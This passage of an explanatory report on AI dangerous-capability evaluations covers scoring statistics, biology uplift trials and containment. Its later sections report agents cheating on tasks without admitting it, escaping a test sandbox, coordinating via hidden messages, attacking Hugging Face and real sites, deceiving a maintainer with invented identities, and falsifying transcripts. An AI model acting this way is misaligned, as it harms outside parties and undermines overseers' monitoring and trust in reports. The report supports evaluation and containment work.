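METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes most of the evidence on long tasks. The uncertainty is large because there are few long tasks and Sol cheated on some of the most informative ones. An end-to-end test with only one or two ranges has the same weakness.

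Evaluators cannot reliably find out whether a model cheated by asking it. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. Sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

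Someone therefore has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. AISI does this by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI tools to search transcripts for cheating, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Reading transcripts is a lot of work, since many from AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were as long as a novel, and an attack on a range can leave a much longer record. It also reveals refusals, lost information and broken machines, so it guards against false failures too.

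### What a few runs can show

A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could still fail ten runs out of ten. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 5% with the same confidence, the assessor would need 59 failures in a row.

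The true success rate is also uncertain when a model succeeds only a few times. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs in April 2026, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (a two-sided 95% interval). AISI gave four older models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, only five runs each with the full 100 million tokens. None completed the attack, but five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. The number of steps they completed is more informative, because a model that usually stops halfway is unlikely to finish 45% of the time.

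Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in one of ten runs when CAISI tested it on the same range. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. One genuine success supports that conclusion, but the success rate is much less certain. It could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 45%, and a model with the higher rate would be much more useful to an attacker.

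Scoring by the best of several runs can also mislead, because a model that usually fails can still pass. If one success in 16 attempts is enough, as on OpenAI's range, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would pass 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56%, of such tests. The table shows how the result depends on the scoring rule.

| True success rate | Fails all of 10 runs | Succeeds at least once in 16 | Succeeds at least twice in 16 |
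|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 1% |
| 5% | 60% | 56% | 19% |
| 10% | 35% | 81% | 49% |
| 20% | 11% | 97% | 86% |
| 30% | 3% | Over 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the 11 scenarios on OpenAI's range. If all 11 had been equally hard, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would have produced that result on average. The scenarios were not equally hard, so the model probably succeeded often on some and never on others. The pass count alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

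Even with only two attempts per task, a model's score can depend on how successes are counted. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), GPT-5 attempted 104 web security tasks twice in the same scaffold. It solved 70 tasks each time, but only 59 both times and 81 at least once. Its score was therefore 67% for either attempt alone, 57% if a task had to be solved both times, and 78% if one success was enough.

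The right scoring rule depends on the attacker. Best-of-16 scoring is reasonable, and may even be too strict, for a criminal who will take any victim and loses nothing when an attempt fails. The average success rate matters more for an attacker with one well-watched target, because a failed attempt would alert the defenders. Assessors can let readers apply either rule by publishing the number of successes and attempts for every scenario. McFadyen and colleagues use an intermediate rule, counting a task as within a model's ability only if the model completes it in at least two independent attempts, which removes most lucky results.

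### What a report must state before a failure counts

A failed end-to-end run is evidence of inability only if readers can rule out the other explanations. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds, after finding that on some benchmarks a change of scaffold can change which models look best. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a report should give:

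- the limits on each run, and whether success or progress was still rising when the runs reached them
- the scaffold and tools, how the scaffold handled a full context window, and what other scaffolds the assessor tried
- the number of runs, the number of successes, and the range of success rates compatible with them
- how far each run got and why it stopped
- how often the model refused or a safety filter blocked it
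- how the assessor confirmed that the test could be solved and that its scoring worked
- who or what read the transcripts, and how the assessor counted any cheating

Few published failures meet this standard, but some come much closer than others. Sonnet 4.5's failure on The Last Ones is fairly good evidence that it could not complete the task, because its progress levelled off far from the endpoint while it still had tokens left. Sol's failure on Zero Energy is weaker evidence, since AISI thinks a different set-up might have changed the result.

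Even a well-documented failure in an end-to-end run applies only to attackers with resources similar to the assessor's. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could improve an AI agent with a modest amount of computing power. Using eight hours on one advanced chip, or the equivalent, they raised an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% relative to its starting level. An assessor who tests a model as released, but wants to rule out harm from attackers who can modify it, has to leave a margin for such improvements or try to make them before testing.

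## Can experts score a written plan instead of watching it carried out?

Experts can score a written plan, and a low score is useful evidence that the plan would fail. A high score is much weaker evidence that it would work, because graders can miss an error that would stop the work in practice. Assessors use this method mainly in biology, where carrying out a plan is slow, expensive and sometimes far too dangerous. In cybersecurity, a model can usually try its plan on a simulated network.

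Assessors give participants a time limit and a scenario that describes an actor's aims and resources. Some participants have a model and the internet, and others have only the internet. The model may also work alone. Each person or team writes a full plan, and experts score it against a rubric, a list of what earns points. They usually score accuracy (whether the steps are right), completeness (whether the necessary details are there) and feasibility (whether the actor could carry out the plan with the resources available). Some rubrics also list critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole plan. Ideally, the experts do not know who had the model.

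Simpler tests have also become too easy. Models are close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

### The first three trials

The RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without language models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, described a trial of GPT-4. Anthropic reported a third trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.

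| | RAND | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 12 main teams of three researchers | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Groups of 8 to 10 hired participants |
| Work | One attack plan | Five separate written tasks | One plan for acquiring a weapon |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours | Up to two days |
| Graders | Four experts in biology and four in security | One expert, a second to confirm the scores, and a model as a final check | The consultancy Deloitte |
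| Result | 3.30 out of 9 with models, 3.52 without | Accuracy higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students | 63% with Opus 4, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, 25% without a model |

In RAND's trial, teams with models scored slightly lower than teams without them, but if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With 12 teams, the trial could detect only differences of about one point or more. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards.

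The teams' skills mattered more. After RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, the study had three teams that worked on the same scenario with the same model, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The lowest-scoring team knew little about biology or language models. The highest-scoring team was expert in language models, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to its careful reading of academic papers.

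OpenAI's trial was closer to a written component battery. Each task covered a different stage and a different biological agent, and took about 20 to 30 minutes. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

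The Anthropic trial found the largest effect. A version of Opus 4 without safeguards raised the average score by a factor of 2.53, yet every participant's plan had at least one critical failure. The rubric gave credit for partly correct plans, so the average score could more than double even though no plan would have worked.

Such trials were rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with conducting one.

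### What a plan reveals, and what it leaves out

Suppose a plan for robbing Harrow Freight uses an administrator's password in the second step but obtains it only in the fifth. Each step might be correct by itself, so a component battery would not reveal the mistake, but an expert who reads the whole plan can see that the steps are in the wrong order. Models make this kind of error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes models that could find the pieces for a DNA design but struggled to join them in the right order.

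Experts can also check whether the parts of a written plan are consistent. One RAND team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, because it had built its operational planning on mistaken biological assumptions. The plan would have seemed one of the better ones on its operational score alone.

Planners can also choose their own route. Another RAND team chose a route that avoided some of the hardest technical work. The team scored 4.75 for operations, compared with 3.25 for the internet-only team in the same scenario, and lost only a quarter of a point for biology.

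RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalises an unbalanced plan. Scores of 1.25 and 4.50 give 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. But the penalty is too small when a single flaw would make the whole plan fail. A plan with unworkable biology (1) and flawless operations (9) would score 3, the same as one that scored 3 on both.

A written plan provides no evidence of hands-on skill. It can include a fallback in case a culture dies, but it doesn't show whether the writer would notice the problem in time or could carry out the fallback. The writer also doesn't have to make decisions while living material deteriorates. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, partly because they leave out practical know-how and access to materials.

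These omissions mostly make a good plan look more dangerous than it is, but they can also make a bad plan look less dangerous than it is. A real actor could try the plan and would probably have longer than two days, so a critical failure in the written version would stop them only if they couldn't find and fix it.

### What changed in 2026

The two trials in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview used biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures.

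| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but even their best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

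The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. That may be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Small differences between models in such trials are hard to interpret.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist. If this holds up in more than five runs, assessors could use the model alone to quickly estimate how good people's written plans would be with its help.

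In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that was both credible and substantially better because of the model. Anthropic would have considered even one notable. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic replaced individuals with five teams of three. The teams combined knowledge of the subject, language models and operations, a mix similar to the one RAND had suggested for its own teams. All five plans still had critical gaps.

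The purpose of the trials had also changed. The Opus 4 trial was part of an assessment of whether the model could help people acquire and misuse weapons. By 2026, Anthropic was already treating its strongest models as if they could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The scenario trials tested whether a model could help create new weapons, which normally takes rare expertise.

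In the evaluations described in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, experts developed scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped and how feasible the results were. The card lists no protocol trial or scenario trial. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

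Scoring a written plan saves effort, but an expert's opinion of how much a model helped is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The three experts may have worked on different problems, used the model differently or had different standards, and readers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

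OpenAI's tests of its 2026 models include short-answer questions about protocols and Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory workflow. The models attempt both without a human partner, so neither test is a direct successor to OpenAI's 2024 trial.

### Do the graders agree?

RAND's eight experts first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained that score first, then the expert who gave the highest, then the others. Everyone then scored the plan again. This is a form of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert opinions.

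Mouton and colleagues report that the experts agreed on most plans from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. But discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the 0.22-point gap between teams with and without models. Four experts scored the top team's plan without the formal discussion because the team finished late. That plan scored 5.24, and a half-point drop would have put it behind another team's 5.11.

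Discussion probably makes scores more accurate, because one expert can point out an error that the others missed. But it makes the final scores less independent, so agreement among them is poor evidence that a different panel would reach the same result. The same applies to OpenAI's trial if the second expert saw the first's scores before confirming them.

Anthropic's accounts of the Opus 4 and Mythos Preview trials give average results but no measure of agreement between graders. Anthropic says in the Opus 4 system card that a separate test of 33 knowledge questions had "low scoring reliability" because people graded it. A whole plan may be even harder to grade consistently, though a list of specific critical failures leaves less room for judgement than a general feasibility score.

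In June 2026, Anthropic had six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from a hypothetical plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference to the scores, teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

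When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the non-specialists' plans. Anthropic concludes that non-specialists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise. It's also possible that the plans differed in ways the graders did not notice. For example, the specialists saw a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Every team had the model, so the exercises don't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

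### Fluent plans with fatal errors

Language models write long, confident text, which can raise a score without improving the plan. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details. The company noted that people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find, so some of the gain in completeness may reflect better note-taking.

Short answers can lower a plan's score. On one of Anthropic's automated planning tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Mythos 5's answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric. This took its score below Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable ability, although Anthropic did not think it was less capable than Mythos Preview.

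Errors that sound plausible are a more serious problem. Graders in the Mythos Preview scenario trial found that the model had developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without questioning them. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its figures were guesses and that others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others tended to build on them.

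Several experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that users may fail to recognise its mistakes in unfamiliar areas. Graders can have the same difficulty outside their own field, so scores are probably too high for the parts of a plan they understand least. Scores can also be too low when a plan uses a sound method that the rubric's writers did not think of.

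Assessors could measure how often graders miss fatal errors by inserting known ones into some plans and counting how many the graders find. Suppose graders catch each error 80% of the time, independently. They would pass 20% of plans with one fatal error but only 0.16% of plans with four, because they would have to miss all four. As models improve and their plans contain fewer errors, a finding of no fatal errors becomes less trustworthy unless the graders improve too.

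### What would a dangerous score be?

OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for greater concern, although in principle only a 10 meant the step would succeed. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

In its Opus 4 trial, Anthropic set its risk thresholds as multiples of the control group's score. Up to 2.8 times that score was acceptable, and five times or more would mean significant additional risk. But the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative condition was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

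Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the lower limit of 2.8, but it would have been above it if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. With 8 to 10 people in a group and scores that varied widely, chance could easily cause a three-point difference. Anthropic sensibly did not treat the limit as exact, and judged the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

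The Mythos Preview threshold is easier to interpret because it counts critical failures, meaning fatal errors. An average of 1.8 means participants make 10% of the 18 possible critical failures. If the failures were independent and equally likely, about 15% of protocols would have none, but they may cluster in the same protocols. A group could average 1.8 if everyone made one or two critical failures, or if 90% made none and the rest made all 18. The second group would be far more dangerous, so assessors should also report how many protocols contained no critical failures.

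### The document can be dangerous

A successful end-to-end run with a stand-in endpoint produces a harmless file or organism, but a successful planning trial may produce usable instructions for causing harm, which the participants will remember.

OpenAI used a different biological agent for each task, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. It also limited the number of participants, checked their criminal records, made them sign confidentiality agreements and kept the tasks and rubric largely private. The biologists worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones, and some of them used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

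Splitting up the tasks made the trial safer, but OpenAI then could not test whether people could put the stages in order and keep them consistent. Keeping rubrics private likewise makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores. A harmless subject, like the plant disease in Anthropic's exercises, avoids much of this conflict, because participants can write a complete plan and more people can safely examine it.

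### Checking protocols in a laboratory

The most direct way to test a protocol's score is to carry out the protocol, as AISI has done for some protocols written by AI models. Two AI models grade the protocols on a 10-point feasibility rubric, where a protocol scoring below 5 lacks at least one essential component. Models first wrote protocols that met this standard in late 2024, and AISI later found in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible.

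Laboratory tests of the protocols are better evidence than a grader's opinion, but AISI's report does not say how many protocols it tested, how it selected them or how closely the results matched the scores. Testing only high-scoring protocols can reveal scores that are too generous but not ones that are too harsh, so a full check would also include some low-scoring protocols. The results also depend on who does the laboratory work, because a skilled scientist may correct an omission without thinking about it, while a novice following the same protocol would fail.

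AISI also tested people without a scientific background. Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 10% did, about 34% would succeed with one, and if 30% did, about 67% would.

A feasible protocol still has to be carried out, and few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks even with a model's help. Anthropic says that even a perfect score on its virology protocol would leave a large gap between the protocol and the finished work, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. Assessors could measure that gap by giving novices a harmless protocol that experts have already used successfully. Any failures would then come mainly from carrying it out, showing how much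 a good plan helps someone without the skill to follow it.

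## What do end-to-end runs cost, and what can go wrong in them?

Having a model or a person carry out a pathway costs more than scoring answers or plans. Computing is often a small part of the cost, with more spent on building the environment, reviewing what the model did and, in biology, paying participants. Since July 2026, assessors have also had to include the cost of containment, because agents in cyber tests at AISI, OpenAI and Irregular acted against real targets.

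### What the computing costs

When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it included only the charge for using the model in its cost per success. OpenAI published the averages for the single tasks that the model solved.

| Category | Average success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | 80% | $5.90 |
| Network attack | 79% | $32.80 |
| Evasion | 49% | $17.90 |

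A success in network attack cost more than five times as much as one in vulnerability research, probably because each attempt was longer. The model succeeded about equally often in both, so failed attempts don't explain the difference.

Cost per success can't be calculated for Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, because GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of them. The figure is also unreliable when a model has only just begun to succeed. If 100 runs cost $50 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $5,000, but if luck had made two of them succeed, it would be $2,500.

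Computing costs alone do not make end-to-end tests more expensive than task batteries. If a model made five attempts at each of 22 single tasks, at $32.80 per attempt, the battery would cost about $3,600. Twelve runs on the Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run. This is only a rough comparison because the models and prices differ. However, the battery would produce 110 results on 22 problems, compared with 12 results on a single problem from the range.

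Costs rise when assessors test several models under several conditions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations before a release, on the new model and on at least one older model for comparison. At $30 each, 5,000 simulations would cost $150,000.

### What people's time costs

Component batteries also take a lot of work to build. In November 2024, AISI said its evaluation suites, which covered several kinds of risk, had taken thousands of hours of staff time. Zero Energy alone took five months. Assessors can reuse a battery or a range on later models, so the building time per model falls until the test becomes too easy or its contents leak.

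Reading transcripts takes time on every run, and longer runs take more of it. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read them all.

Their software uses language models to label what an agent was doing at each point, and lets a reviewer trace every label back to the transcript. This makes the work manageable, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that reviewers who use language models have many choices about how to analyse a run. Two reviewers could therefore produce different accounts of the same run.

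Investigating an incident can cost much more. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to study the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts. The credits therefore come to roughly $300 per transcript, although they also paid for experiments and for analysing the agents' messages. Producing a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost less than that. The researchers still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

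Human participants are probably the largest cost of end-to-end runs in biology. If every novice in the 2025 laboratory trial had attended every session, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would cost about $480,000, before staff, materials or laboratory space. An assessor can spread the cost of a cyber range over later models, but a biology trial needs new participants for each one. OpenAI, by contrast, can reuse the baseline set by the 19 scientists who answered its protocol questions.

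A laboratory trial also needs approval before its first session, which adds paperwork and delay. In the United States, an ethics board normally reviews research on human participants, and a biosafety committee reviews much of the work with engineered genetic material. Figures for the cost of these reviews in trials of AI assistance do not appear to have been published.

### Delay to a release

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release. That is plenty of time for component tasks but may be barely enough for a long attack, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. An assessor could do many such runs in parallel, but would have little chance to repair a faulty range and start again.

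A laboratory trial takes too long to fit into the testing period before a model's release. In the 2025 trial, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and newer models had replaced the ones tested before the results appeared. Such a trial is more useful for judging the next generation of models than for deciding whether to release the ones it tested.

Accidents during testing can cause longer delays. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until late August. It also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, partly because of the break-in and partly because of Astra's own abilities.

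### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

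In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The ten affected runs were 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. This difference is weaker evidence about the two models than it seems, because the runs influenced one another. One agent publicly offered to work with others and left accounts and files that later agents used. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

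The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI names several other choices that contributed:

- It did not tell the agents how they could use the internet, or forbid them to deceive people.
- It made an error in some prompts that led agents to conclude they could not solve the task within its limits.
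- It had no live monitoring designed for the test. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, after which staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.
- It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The faulty prompts do not fully explain this behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task. AISI is also unsure when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world.

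### A break-in that began with separate tasks

The Hugging Face incident was larger, and it began in a component battery. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 separate tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

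Agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software, and then found a way onto the internet. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

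The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct strings without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to reject strings obtained that way. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its string, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

Tasks without a known solution played a large part in the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR found that some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.

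OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May, staff on one team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

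An ExploitGym task covers only a small part of a harmful pathway, but running the tasks was still dangerous because the agents were persistent and had reduced safeguards, a great deal of computing and a way to reach real systems. OpenAI was also running tens of thousands of agents, which made it more likely that one would find a way out and share it with the rest. End-to-end runs tend to be more hazardous because they often give a model more time and wider access. But an assessor should base containment on what the agents could reach and do, even if each task takes only minutes.

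The incident also undermined the test as a measurement, because an assessor can't treat attempts as independent if agents share their discoveries. METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Reviewers can't rely on transcripts to expose cheating if agents can alter them.

### A fictional company with a real address

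The incident at Irregular happened in its multi-stage scenarios and involved much less ingenuity. Irregular had failed to notice that the fictional company's name in one scenario matched a real internet domain. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, according to OpenAI, but a configuration error gave them access. Models from several developers attacked the real website, apparently believing that it was part of the test. They extracted credentials and reached a production database. Irregular says the site lacked common protections, so the attack reveals little about how capable the models were.

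Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A pilot of 100 runs would almost certainly have included none. But if the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, an assessor running 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one.

### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, about two months after the incident. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and it checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

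OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. It also promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on internet access, lowered safeguards and the conditions for stopping a test. Irregular is expanding its human review of runs and plans to recheck fictional names before each test, since people register new domains all the time.

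Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra support that warning. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in simulations that AISI reported in September, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another.

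Live monitoring is also harder in cyber tests than elsewhere. The assessor has asked the model to attack something, so most of what the model does looks suspicious, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag legitimate actions. Suppose a monitor catches every real breach but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. If 1 run in 10,000 contains a breach, staff would get about 100 false alarms for every real breach.

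### What tighter containment takes away

Assessors chose end-to-end runs largely for their realism, and some of the new controls reduce it.

| Control | What it helps to prevent | What the test may lose |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Attacks on outsiders | Tools and information that a real attacker would have |
| Rules about permitted targets and methods | Deception of real people | A common method of attack, unless the range includes simulated people |
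| Monitoring that can stop a run | Long attacks that nobody notices | Legitimate runs that a false alarm cuts short |
| Proof that a task is solvable | Rule-breaking by agents with no legitimate way forward | Tests in which nobody knows a way in |
| Separate systems for each run | Agents passing on discoveries | Little realism, but it costs more |

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers rely on the internet. One compromise is to give the model a private copy of the tools and pages an attacker would probably want. This makes the simulation more expensive to build, and the copy may leave out something the model would have found useful. Even a narrow connection can be risky, as shown by the shared service at OpenAI, which existed so that agents could install software without general internet access.

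Assessors can easily prove in advance that a task is solvable if they planted a weak route, but this is harder in a range without one, such as Zero Energy. The July incidents suggest that models are more likely to break the rules when they can't find a legitimate solution, so ranges without a planted route need the strictest containment.

Keeping the runs on separate systems does not have this drawback. It stops agents from helping one another and makes the results closer to independent, so the success rate better reflects how often an agent succeeds on its own.

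Most of the other losses make a model look less capable than it would be if a real attacker used it, so tight containment makes it harder to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### A success can be dangerous to keep

A successful end-to-end run also creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from knowledge itself. Its transcript contains a working method, including the order of the steps and how the model recovered from its mistakes, whereas component scores show only how often a model succeeded at each skill.

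The danger depends on how much of that method would work elsewhere. A route through weaknesses that AISI planted in an invented network is of little use to a criminal, but an attack on current software can be used at once, even if it came from a component task. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a widely used browser's JavaScript engine. The model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Anyone who obtains the transcript could attack users who haven't yet installed a fix.

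Checking a run more thoroughly exposes its method to more people. METR's researchers needed over a thousand unredacted transcripts to investigate the Hugging Face incident. An assessor can publish success rates, steps completed and costs while keeping the transcripts private, but then outsiders can't check whether a success came from a shortcut. Letting a few independent reviewers read the transcripts under secure conditions partly solves this problem.

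Agents can also spread the information themselves. In AISI's incident, an agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge. During the Hugging Face attack, Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI. Besides helping attackers, a leak like this could let later models learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test.

The hazard lasts longer in biology because nobody can patch an organism's vulnerabilities the way a company patches a browser. Using a benign organism reduces the danger, but a record of how novices solved problems might still help someone working with a harmful one. Assessors can reduce this risk by choosing a procedure with detailed public instructions. However, participants may then succeed by following those instructions, and the trial would reveal less about what the model adds.

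## Which design allows comparison across models and years?

Component batteries usually allow better comparisons across models and years than end-to-end runs do, because they contain more tasks and assessors can repeat them cheaply. However, batteries become too easy as models improve, and models may learn their contents. Testers can also track trends with a set of whole attacks if they keep the set stable.

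A trend is valid only if changes in the score come from changes in the models. Every model therefore has to attempt the same tasks, or tasks whose difficulty the assessor can compare. The set-up, including the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and scoring, has to stay the same. The test must include enough tasks that one or two can't decide the result. The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because the assessor can't tell which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%.

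The way a test scores refusals can affect comparisons across models. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model answered 63% correctly, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. A trend in those scores would partly reflect changes in how often models refused.

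### A trend from AISI's narrow tasks

One of the clearest trends in cyber ability comes from AISI's narrow suite of component tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of human completion times for the rest. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

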